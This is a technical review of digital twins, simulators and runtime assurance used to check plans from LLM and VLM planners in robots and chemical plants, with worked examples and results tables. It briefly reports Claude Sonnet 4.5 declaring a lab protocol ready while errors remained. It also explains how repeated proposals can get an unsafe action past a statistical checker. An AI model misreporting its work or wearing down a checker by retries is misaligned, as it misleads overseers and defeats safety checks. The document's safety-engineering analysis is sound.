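A general simulator uses the laws of mechanics to compute how objects move in any scene an engineer describes. A digital twin represents one system and tracks it with live data. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly. A "digital model" has no automatic link to the equipment, a "digital shadow" receives data from it automatically, and a "digital twin" also sends data back. Many papers use "digital twin" for all three.

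A learned video predictor is a neural network trained on recordings to generate images of what the camera would show after a given action. It contains no explicit physics. It can learn effects that are hard to program, such as how a cloth crumples, but it may also show a cup passing through a table.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a dissertation based on case studies and prototypes, gives the digital twin two roles. The twin describes the plant's current state to the language model, and it offers services that the model can call, including simulation. Xia names dependence on precise digital representations as a limitation and still wants people to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

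To test a plan, the software copies the state estimate ŝ into the simulator and runs the plan π with assumed physical properties θ̂, such as mass and friction:

predicted result = Sim(ŝ, π, θ̂)

It then checks whether anything collided and whether the cup is standing on the shelf at the end. If the result is acceptable, the real robot may start. Otherwise the language model receives an explanation, such as "the elbow hits the lamp in step 3", and writes another plan.

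The prediction can fail because θ̂ is wrong, because ŝ was already wrong when the software copied it, or because the world has changed since then. Fixing one of these errors often doesn't correct the others.

### Closed lids and overheating reactors

A simulated run can catch physical errors before laboratory robots make them. Hsu, Setty and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory built a system called PRISM, which is unrelated to the PRISM in the household study described earlier. A language model turns a written procedure into commands for a pipetting robot, a transfer arm and several other machines. The laboratory's usual control software first sends those commands to simulated machines. The simulation stops at the first collision or missing object and returns a description of the problem in plain English. The team measured the laboratory to place the simulated machines and describes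 no live data feed, so under the strict vocabulary the simulation is a digital model.

Five of the six models tested, all from 2025, forgot to open the machine that heats the samples and the one that measures them. On real equipment, the arm would have pushed a plate into a closed lid. The simulator caught this, and the models corrected it within three runs. (GPT-5 made no errors in the first place.)

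Self-review was much less effective. In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and fixed an error in its plan that left two plates in the same machine. It then declared the protocol ready, even though the lids were still closed and some plates were turned the wrong way.

The simulator also missed an error by the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which left out the step that peels the seal off the plate before the measurement. The protocol passed because measuring a sealed plate causes no collision and the simulator does not model liquids or chemistry. A researcher found the omission. The team ran a protocol for copying DNA on the real robots and got results consistent with a scientist's manual run, but tested a longer cell-staining protocol only on the computer.

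Vyas, Gill and colleagues apply the same idea to faults in process plants. A conventional monitoring program detects and identifies a fault, and a language model proposes a recovery plan. The simulator runs the plan with that fault present, and ordinary code checks the result against the plant's limits. If the plan fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again. If no plan passes in time, a safety system takes over.

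In one case, deposits inside a reactor slowed heat removal, and the temperature kept rising even though the cooling valve was almost fully open. The accepted plan reduced the inflow, so the reactor produced less heat and less product.

Two small OpenAI models each faced five kinds of fault in a plant with four connected tanks and three in the reactor, ten times per fault. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 tank runs and 28 of 30 reactor runs, and the older GPT-4o-mini in 41 and 23. (The paper gives totals out of 60 for the tanks, which probably include ten runs without a fault.)

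Explanations did not correct every bad plan. When a sensor in the tank plant was faulty, GPT-4o-mini chose a bypass although the normal route still worked, and feedback corrected only a third of the runs that needed correction. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, feedback corrected none of the runs that needed it. Vyas, Gill and colleagues conclude that retries fix slips but cannot compensate when the model has not located the fault.

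The plant in these tests was a simulation, so the tests don't show how the check performs when a real plant behaves differently. They also assume that the fault has been labelled correctly. If the monitoring program mistakes a leak for a broken level sensor, the simulator runs a plant without a leak, and a plan to keep filling the tank passes. The simulator also cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has modelled.

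This design developed in stages. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a control task from 60% to 85% by returning errors to the model, but left digital twins to future work. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) then required each corrective action to pass validation before it was sent to the plant.

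A language model's forecast is a poor substitute for the simulator. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, compared a model's temperature predictions for a small heater with the solution of the heater's equations. After 30 seconds, the prediction was 3.3 degrees too high. In other examples, the models ignored heat losses or treated 30 seconds as a single step.

### When the physics is wrong

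A camera can measure a cup's position but not how slippery the cup is. Suppose a robot puts the cup on a 29° slope, where it will stay only if the friction coefficient is at least tan 29°, or about 0.55. With a best guess of 0.60, the simulator predicts that the cup will stay. But if that guess has a standard deviation of 0.07, the cup has about a 25% chance of sliding.

The digital twin in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) draws several plausible sets of values for mass, friction and other properties, rather than relying on one best guess. It simulates the action with each set and counts the failures. On the slope, four draws would include at least one slide about 68% of the time. In the live system, a vision-language model estimates the properties from an image, and its confidence determines how widely the values vary.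 The experiment used fixed ranges to separate the benefit of sampling from the quality of those estimates.

A simulated arm placed objects on seesaws, ramps and stacks in 11 settings, with 60 trials per method in each. The researchers used one physics engine to choose the placements and another to score them, so the twin was not tested against its own physics. They also added a 4 mm error to the placements. A trial failed if the placement made any object move more than 3 cm or turn more than 20 degrees within three seconds.

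| How the software chose a placement | Tipping failures | Sliding failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 25.0% | 32.9% |
| Shape, with a margin for position error | 0.3% | 32.9% |
| Physics, one best guess | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| Physics, four sampled guesses | 18.3% | 11.7% |

Sampling led to fewer tipping and sliding failures than using the best guess. A simple margin for position error nearly eliminated tipping without any physics simulation. Tipping in these tests depends on a few millimetres of placement, and the margin keeps objects away from the balance point. The margin did not reduce sliding, because an object's shape does not indicate its friction. In a simpler test without the arm, combining sampling with the margin reduced tipping failures to 0.5% and sliding failures to 2.9%.

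More draws would help with tipping. In the simpler test, which left out the margin, tipping failures fell from 36% with four draws to 15% with sixteen. The robot comparison ran only in simulation, so the real-world benefit is untested.

*VPTwin* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds a video predictor to the simulator to address errors in the simulated physics. GPT-6 Astra builds a simulated copy of the scene from a recorded demonstration. The simulator runs each proposed action ten times with different physical properties and slightly different object positions. The video predictor then uses the current image, the action and those ten runs to generate a video of what the real camera should show. A VLM accepts the action only if both the main simulated run and the generated video look successful. Otherwise, it can revise the action up to three times.

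The researchers had recordings of only successful demonstrations. A predictor trained on those alone tends to show success even after a bad action, so they added 118 simulated failures to its training data.

Tests on a real two-armed robot compared VPTwin with SIMPACT, a planner that checks its plans only in simulation. The tests included seven trials of standing a cup upright and five of opening and closing a drawer. Rejected plans were also run to check whether each rejection was justified.

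| | SIMPACT | VPTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Cup plans accepted | 6, of which 4 failed | 3, none failed |
| Cup plans rejected | 1, which failed | 4, all failed |
| Drawer plans accepted | 3, of which 1 failed | 5, none failed |
| Drawer plans rejected | 2, both failed | 0 |
| Bad plans accepted | 5 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

Five of SIMPACT's nine accepted plans failed, and none of VPTwin's eight did. That comparison favors VPTwin's checker, because VPTwin's planner also had demonstrations and worked in six short stages. All five of its drawer plans were good, so the checker had no bad ones to reject. The last row is a fairer measure of the checkers, but four bad plans is a small sample. A checker that accepts half of all bad plans would reject four in a row 6% of the time. A proper comparison would require giving both checkers the same plans.

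Rejecting bad plans also does not complete the task. VPTwin stood the cup upright in three of seven trials, compared with two for SIMPACT. Its main advantage in those trials was that it would have kept the robot still when it had no good plan.

The video predictor is not a fully independent check either, because it takes the simulated runs as input and learned about failure only from the simulator. It may therefore also miss real failures that the simulator never produces.

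### Practising recovery in a twin

A twin can also be used to prepare recovery skills long before the robot needs them. In Liu, Cheng and colleagues' *Recova* (2026), a coding agent builds a twin of a robot's workstation from recordings. It adjusts the objects' positions and contact properties until a replayed movement matches the real camera images. The agent then attempts the task in the twin, diagnoses failures, and develops skills to recover from them, such as pushing down a ring caught on the tip of a peg. It developed 25 such skills for four tasks.

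Unlike failures on hardware, failures in a twin can't break anything and don't require someone to reset the scene. Timing also matters less, because a recovery skill has to work in many similar situations, so the twin doesn't have to match the room at the moment of use.

On real robots, the initial controllers completed 19 of 80 trials. They completed 62 after further training on the robots' own successes and human demonstrations, and 70 with recovery skills switched on. The improvement from recovery skills appeared in all four tasks, although a difference of eight trials could still be chance. How much the twin contributed to that improvement is also unclear, because the recoveries on real robots used a controller trained on both human and simulated demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues did not test a version without the simulated practice. They acknowledge that the real workstation has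 contacts, sensing conditions and failures that the twin cannot fully anticipate.

### When the copy is out of date

A twin with perfect physics and accurate sensors will still mislead a planner if it lags behind the room. Hu and colleagues' twin moves every object to its last observed position ten times a second, but new positions arrive only every two to three seconds, so it would look live on a screen while showing positions that are seconds old. If someone takes a cup between updates, the twin will test the plan as if the cup were still there.

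VPTwin has a longer gap between observing the scene and acting. It plans the first stage from a real image, then plans each later stage from the predicted outcome of the previous one. The robot executes the full movement only after all six stages have passed, with no new observations in between. A small error in the first prediction can therefore carry through the other five, and the system cannot detect that somebody has moved the cup.

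Vyas and Mercangöz encountered late synchronisation on real equipment. A language model had to hold the average temperature of two small heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. In the simulated version, the researchers paused the heaters while the model worked, and a decision took 12 seconds on average. The real heaters kept running, and a decision took 34 seconds on average. According to the researchers, when the model had to revise an answer, the latest temperatures no longer matched the expected ones, which led to more revisions and more delay.

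With GPT-3.5, the average temperature error was 1.0 degrees on the real heaters and 0.6 in simulation. Delay cannot explain all of that gap, because a conventional controller, which needs very little computing time, also had a larger error on the real heaters (0.8 degrees, compared with 0.2 in simulation).

Faster checking shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. Hu and colleagues' twin takes about half a second to test seven possible placements, each with three sets of physical properties, so most of its delay comes from perception. Taking another image just before the robot moves would catch many changes if the software compares that image with the copy it used for the test.

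### The knocked camera in the twin

A digital twin can be fully up to date and still have a cup in the wrong place. In a paper on retraining robots with human demonstrations, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) built a twin of a real robot arm, which follows the arm's workspace through a camera. A virtual arm attempts each task first, which takes one or two seconds, and the real arm receives the commands only if the virtual one reaches its goal without a collision. This safeguard would also suit a language model, though the controller in the paper is not one.

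The software converts image positions to table positions with a scale and an offset that the researchers calibrated once. If the work area is 100 cm wide and spans 1,000 pixels, a knock that shifts the image by 40 pixels moves every object in the twin by 4 cm. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion has to be estimated again if anyone moves or tilts the camera.

Suppose the cup-carrying robot tests its plan in such a twin. The release point is actually 2 cm past the shelf's edge, but the twin, like the runtime monitor's record, places it 2 cm inside. The simulated cup therefore stands on the shelf and the plan passes, but the real cup falls when the robot releases it.

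A more accurate physics model would not change this result. Hu and colleagues' sampling would repeat the test with heavier and more slippery cups, but it would still place every cup 2 cm inside the edge. A margin for position error would help if it were larger than 4 cm, but they based theirs on a calibration accurate to 2.5 mm. This is another common-cause failure because the planner and the twin share the same position error.

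### When a mismatch exposes the fault

A twin makes a prediction that the robot can later compare with a measurement:

mismatch = measured − predicted

Whether the mismatch reveals the fault depends on the sensor. If the robot moves the cup 30 cm along the table, the twin's prediction and the camera's reading of the new position are both off by the same 4 cm, so the mismatch is zero. But the twin also predicted where the fingers would touch the cup when the gripper first approached it. The arm's joint sensors, which don't rely on the camera, show that contact came 4 cm away from that point.

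One such mismatch does not identify the cause, since somebody may have moved the cup. If the next few objects are all 4 cm off in the same direction, the camera is the most likely cause. Similar checks work in process plants. If 10 litres a minute flow into a tank and 8 flow out, the contents should grow by 2 litres a minute. If they grow by only 0.5, the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong.

Small mismatches are normal, so the software needs a threshold. One of the limits in Vyas, Gill and colleagues' reactor monitor is three standard deviations from normal operation. If the noise follows a bell curve and the readings are independent, a sensor read once a second would cross that limit about 230 times a day without any fault. A practical system therefore has to wait for several deviations or a single very large one.

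Waiting is risky if the twin keeps correcting itself towards the camera. Suppose the robot is switched on when the trolley hits the camera. The twin still has the cup in the right place, so the next image produces a mismatch of 4 cm. If the twin moves its estimate halfway towards each new reading, the successive mismatches are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 cm. With a threshold of 3 cm, only the first triggers an alarm, and a rule that requires two in a row never triggers one. After a few images, the twin has the cup in nearly the same wrong place as the camera does. Hu and colleagues' twin replaces its estimate with each observed position, so it would adopt the camera's error after a single reading.

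The software can keep this evidence by recording each correction before applying it. A knock is distinctive because the cup, the shelf and the table all appear to jump by the same amount at once. Someone moving the cup would not shift the table.

A subtler error is possible when a twin learns its physics from experience, because a bad sensor reading can distort the physics too. Hu and colleagues propose, but have not yet built, a twin that revises its estimate of friction from where an object ends up. Suppose the robot pushes the cup away at 0.5 metres per second and the true friction coefficient is 0.3. The cup slides v²/(2μg), or about 4.2 cm. If the trolley hits the camera during the slide, the camera may report 8.2 cm, and the twin could fit the extra distance by roughly halving its friction coefficient. It would then have both the wrong position and the wrong physics, although its prediction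 for that slide would match the camera better than before. To find the error, the robot needs a prediction it can check without the camera, such as how hard its motors must work to push the cup.

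## What should the system do when it cannot trust its state estimate?

The robot's gripper has just touched the cup 4 cm from where the camera placed it. This shows that something is wrong, but not what, since the camera may have moved or somebody may have nudged the cup. The robot has seven main options:

| Option | Helps when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | The fault is transient, such as a blurred frame | The fault is persistent, so the next image repeats the error |
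| Move the sensor | Something hides the object, or the error changes with the viewpoint | There is no time, or moving is itself risky |
| Slow down | The danger grows with the distance covered before the robot reacts | The danger comes from others, such as faster traffic behind |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The planner is at fault, or the simpler controller needs fewer sensors | Both controllers use the same bad estimate |
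| Stop | The system is safe at rest | The system must keep moving or working to stay safe |
| Ask a person | The person has other information and enough time | The person sees only the same bad data |
| Continue | The next action is safe whichever explanation is right | The next action could do irreversible harm |

Moving the robot can expose some camera shifts that a second look from the same spot would miss. If the knock shifted the camera's readings 4 cm sideways, the error points in the opposite direction in the room when the robot looks from the other side of the table. The two estimates of the cup's position then differ by 8 cm, provided the robot knows its own position. This test would not reveal a shift that makes everything look lower, because that error is the same from every side.

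### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping can be dangerous when the system cannot trust its state estimate. An aeroplane needs airspeed to stay up, a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a heat-producing reaction in a chemical reactor continues even if the control software freezes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, adds robots that are balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. It concludes that no response is safe in every situation and that the right one may be to move to the least risky state available. For an aeroplane that means landing, and for the reactor it could mean cutting the inflow while the cooling keeps running.

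Choosing that state requires knowing the current one. The San Francisco taxi described earlier made the dangerous choice when it pulled over, which is usually a cautious thing to do.

The system can reduce this dependence by choosing a next action that suits every likely explanation. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues distinguish reactive methods, which switch to a fallback after the system has identified a problem, from proactive ones, which keep several responses possible until then. A proactive car approaching a hidden crossing slows enough that it can stop if a pedestrian appears, and drives on if nobody does. Similarly, the robot could lower the cup slowly and open the gripper only after a force sensor in its wrist registers contact with the shelf, which works whether or not the camera has moved.

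### When is another look worth the delay?

Gathering information is a decision like any other. Let p be the probability that the belief is wrong, d the probability that a check would detect this, H the harm of acting on the wrong belief, and C the cost of the check. If correcting the error costs little and false alarms are rare, the robot should check first when

p × d × H > C

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the robot is about to release the cup past the shelf's edge, and that cleaning up a broken cup takes 600 seconds. A second image takes 5 seconds and detects 80% of misplacements. It is worth taking because it saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 seconds of cleanup on average, more than the 5 seconds it takes.

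That calculation treats all misplacements alike. If a knocked camera causes four of the five percentage points, a second image can detect only misplacements in the remaining point. The expected saving falls to 0.01 × 0.8 × 600 = 4.8 seconds, slightly less than the time the image takes. Lowering the cup until it touches takes 12 seconds but doesn't depend on the camera. If it detects 90% of misplacements from either cause, it saves an expected 27 seconds, which makes it the better check even though it is slower.

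### Planners that test their assumptions

Language models rarely run such tests unprompted, at least in older systems. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, built a planner called InfoSeeker that alternates between planning experiments and planning the task. The language model first proposes small experiments, such as moving the arm to several places and reading its position. In a second prompt, it summarises what the results reveal, and in a third, it plans the task. If that plan fails, the cycle starts again.

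They tested it in text simulations, some of which broke the agent's assumptions. Each method had 100 actions per task, including any experiments. The table compares InfoSeeker's success rate with the best of four other methods:

| Altered condition | Gemini Flash 2.0: best other method | Gemini Flash 2.0: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other method | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm misses by a constant offset | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
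| Robot's steering is reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Paint container may be dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Block inventory unknown, one target stack | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Block inventory unknown, several target stacks | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from the first row with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on that task was only 10 points, and on the hardest block task InfoSeeker did worse than simply replanning. Fang and Ke found that most failures on the block tasks came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the experiments. Testing still helped in most conditions. When the researchers instead warned the other planners that they might have misunderstood the environment, the best of them reached only 28% on the simpler block task, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker.

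Both models are old. In the LEAF tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra overcame similar offsets almost every time without a separate testing stage, so current models may need less help with such offsets.

InfoSeeker's arm also reported its true position after each move, so the experiments could reveal the offset. A robot that measures its gripper's position with the knocked camera would also see a 4 cm discrepancy, but might attribute it to the arm. It could still grasp the cup after adjusting the arm's movements to compensate, because the camera misplaces the cup and the gripper by the same amount. But the same adjustment would make it miss a shelf whose position comes from a map stored before the knock. To find the cause, the robot needs an experiment whose result doesn't depend on the camera.

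### How far should a planner commit?

A planner can also act on a guess and find out whether it was right. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) compared cautious agents, which plan only as far as their observations allow, with committed ones, which guess the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal. In one test, an agent had to reach a coin, knowing which of nine rooms held it but not how the rooms were connected. Some committed agents received statistics about the floor plans, such as that room 2 is east of room 1 in 86% of them.

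The researchers ran 100 such problems with three recent models. When the models wrote the actions themselves, every strategy solved at least 99% of the problems. The costs differed, as these averages over the three models show:

| Strategy | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Committed, no statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Committed, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
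| Committed until several failures, then cautious, with statistics | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With statistics, committing saves about 1.8 calls and adds about 1.5 failures. If a call takes 10 seconds, committing is worthwhile only if each failure does less harm than a delay of about 12 seconds, not counting the replanning it triggers. Without statistics, the limit is about 2 seconds. Failures do little harm in this simulation because a blocked move leaves the agent where it was. Dropping a cup is far worse than a 12-second delay, so the cautious strategy is clearly better for a robot that handles cups.

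The comparison favours the committed agents in two ways. Only they received the statistics, although a cautious agent could have used them to decide where to look first. The statistics were also accurate, because they came from the test problems themselves. Huang and colleagues found that models treated the statistics almost as facts when writing formal descriptions for a search program. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes restored a likely connection after observing that it did not exist. If each fact is 86% likely, a route that needs three independent facts is right only 64% of the time.

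In a household version of the test, committing also saved calls and caused more failures when the models wrote the actions themselves. The pattern was less clear when they wrote formal descriptions, largely because the descriptions contained so many mistakes.

### Choosing what the monitor looks at

A runtime monitor can choose its observations too. In *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026), Udupa and Fu trained a neural network to decide which sensor a monitor should query. Their simulated robot carries a chemical through a space with 45 locations and moving obstacles. It fails if it collides or visits the second laboratory before the first. At each step, the monitor may query one of ten proximity sensors, each of which misses 15% of what it should detect, or query none to save resources.

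The network learns to reduce uncertainty, measured by entropy, about whether a failure will occur within the next k steps, rather than uncertainty about the robot's position. If every position the robot could be in is safe, a query to determine which one it is in is not worthwhile.

The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

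| Forecast | Random queries | Learned queries | Perfect knowledge of the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 steps ahead | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 steps ahead | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The learned queries also cost 12% to 15% less than random ones. But random queries are a weak baseline, since a simple rule such as "query the sensor nearest the robot's last known position" might also do well. The monitor also had each sensor's true error rate, which a robot with an unnoticed fault would lack. Entropy is also limited as a safety measure because it is the same for a 5% and a 95% chance of collision. A system still has to weigh the harm, as in the inequality above, before deciding what to do.

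### A fallback that the planner cannot overrule

Runtime assurance lets an untrusted planner act only while a simpler, verified controller could still keep the system safe. It began with the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the systems were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Simplex has an unverified high-performance controller, a safe controller that usually performs less well, and a monitor that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

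*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a programming framework for robots. Its monitor runs once every Δ seconds and hands control to the safe controller unless the robot would stay safe for the next 2Δ seconds whatever the untrusted controller did. One Δ covers the wait until the next check, and the other gives the safe controller time to run. Control returns to the untrusted controller only when the robot is well inside the safe region, so that control does not keep switching between the two.

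A simulated drone flew a test route in 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, but could hit obstacles. The route took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with SOTER. The battery fallback was to land, which the monitor triggered when another 2Δ seconds of the heaviest possible use might leave too little charge for a landing.

Over 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controller prevented 109 potential failures, and the untrusted controller was in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, could prevent this. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) later adapted the framework to widely used robot software and tested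 it in simulation with several robots.

Current work applies the pattern to language models. In *GURU* (2026), learned agents propose, a rules engine decides, and validated software such as a collision-avoidance algorithm provides the verified alternative. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether the rest of the mission would still be possible after a high-level command. Using the pattern does not by itself provide the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. *ADMITBench* (2026) has a separate evaluator judge actions that an LLM proposes for industrial plants, but it disclaims those guarantees because it is a benchmark, not a real-time controller.

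SOTER's proof assumes that the state estimate is accurate within known bounds. If it isn't, the monitor may switch too late, and the safe controller may steer by the same wrong position. A good fallback for a robot with doubtful sensors should therefore use as few sensors as possible. For example, a wheeled robot can brake to a stop without a position estimate.

### The reaction-time budget

The fallback works only if it finishes before the safety margin runs out:

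detection time + decision time + braking time ≤ time until contact

For a robot and a person moving straight towards each other, this becomes a minimum distance at which the monitor must act. Let v be the robot's speed, a its deceleration, w the person's speed, t the combined detection and decision time, and e the largest error in the measured distance. The robot travels vt before it brakes and v²/(2a) while braking, which takes v/a seconds. The person walks throughout. The measured distance must therefore be at least

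vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a) + e

For example, suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared while a person walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. Sensing takes 0.1 seconds and, with Δ at 0.15 seconds, the monitor and the switch take up to 0.3 seconds more, so t is 0.4 seconds. The robot travels 0.4 m in that time and another 0.25 m while braking, and the person walks 1.26 m before the robot stops. If e is 0.1 m, the monitor must act at a distance of about 2.0 m.

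| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m |
| Robot moves at half the speed | 1.3 m |
| Fallback starts half a second late | 3.2 m |
| Distance error is 0.3 m | 2.2 m |
| Decision waits 7.1 seconds for a VLM | 18 m |

Halving the speed saves about 0.7 m, enough to cover a much larger sensing error. This is a good reason to slow down as soon as two sensors disagree, before anyone knows which is wrong. The last row uses the response time of the VLM in LISN, the navigation system described earlier, and shows why an emergency stop cannot wait for a language model.

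### Retries and locked halts

An LLM planner whose plan fails a check usually proposes another. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how this can defeat a checker that relies on a statistical test. If the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of k unsafe proposals is

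1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is 14% for three proposals, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. It rises with repeated proposals even if the planner does not select them to deceive the checker.

A retry limit reduces this risk and the number of wasted attempts when a persistent fault makes every retry fail. Wan and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy. Independently of the planner's proposals, the checker first computes a set of actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. It then accepts only proposals from that set. More retries don't weaken the guarantee, because it covers even the worst action in the set. The remaining risk lies mainly in the state estimate. If the knocked camera has shifted the estimate so far that the true state falls outside the range the checker covers, the set may contain a dangerous action, and the planner could choose it on the first attempt.

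The guarantee also requires that every command from the planner to the motors go through the check, so it no longer holds if a rule waives the check when the planner reports high confidence.

The same principle supports locking a halt so that the planner cannot resume by writing a new plan, as in the task safety contracts described earlier. The lock should block the planner but not the safe controller, which in a reactor must keep operating the cooling valve. When to release the lock depends on what caused the halt. SOTER returns control automatically, which is sensible if the planner misbehaved and the estimate is sound. If the estimate caused the halt, the robot should first pass a test that does not use the suspect sensor. Otherwise a bad estimate may release the lock by making unsafe conditions look safe.

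### Handing over to a person

People can often resolve uncertainty about the state that the robot cannot. Someone in the room can see that the cup is over the edge. A remote operator who has only the knocked camera's image and the computed position "2 cm inside the edge" may approve the release, and the approval then looks like independent confirmation. The operator needs information the planner lacks, such as a view from another camera, or at least the raw images, their age and a list of the sensors that disagree.

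*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention provides little protection when operators lack information, time or authority. Time is often the scarcest. If an operator needs 10 seconds to understand the situation, a robot moving at 1 metre per second will travel 10 metres before the operator can answer. The robot should therefore reach a state it can hold safely before it asks for help. Some systems have nobody to ask. Zheng and colleagues note that Level 4 self-driving cars, for example, operate without a human fallback.

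The robot also has to decide when to ask for help. KnowNo has it ask when several options remain plausible, but a wrong position estimate can leave the model confident in a single option, so the robot doesn't ask.

### Can a system be too cautious?

A robot that stops at every doubt is useless, and it may also be unsafe, because people tired of needless stops may switch the monitor off. The drone took more than twice as long with only its safe controller, and the strictest traffic monitors described earlier certified fewer than one moment in twenty as safe. On this view, designers should accept some risk, as they do with every other machine.

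The reply is that caution reduces performance only slightly if the system applies it only in dangerous moments. SOTER recovered most of the drone's lost speed, and the perception correction for driving in bad weather lengthened successful journeys by only 2.8%. This argument is convincing when the sensors can distinguish dangerous moments from safe ones.

When they cannot, Wan and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let β be the probability that the checker withholds it in the safe state, α the probability that it permits an unsafe action in the other state, and δ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how well the observations distinguish the two. Then

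α + β + δ ≥ 1

Before the robot touches anything, a camera that has been knocked out of position and one that hasn't can produce equally plausible images, so δ is 0. A checker that approves 95% of good releases must then approve at least 95% of bad ones, and no language model or cleverer rule can improve on that. The robot can avoid having to tell the two cases apart by placing the cup far enough from the edge to be safe in both. Or it can gather better evidence with a touch test. If the test detects the shift 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, δ rises to 0.9, and a checker that approves a release whenever the test finds no shift would approve all of the good releases and only 10% of the bad ones.
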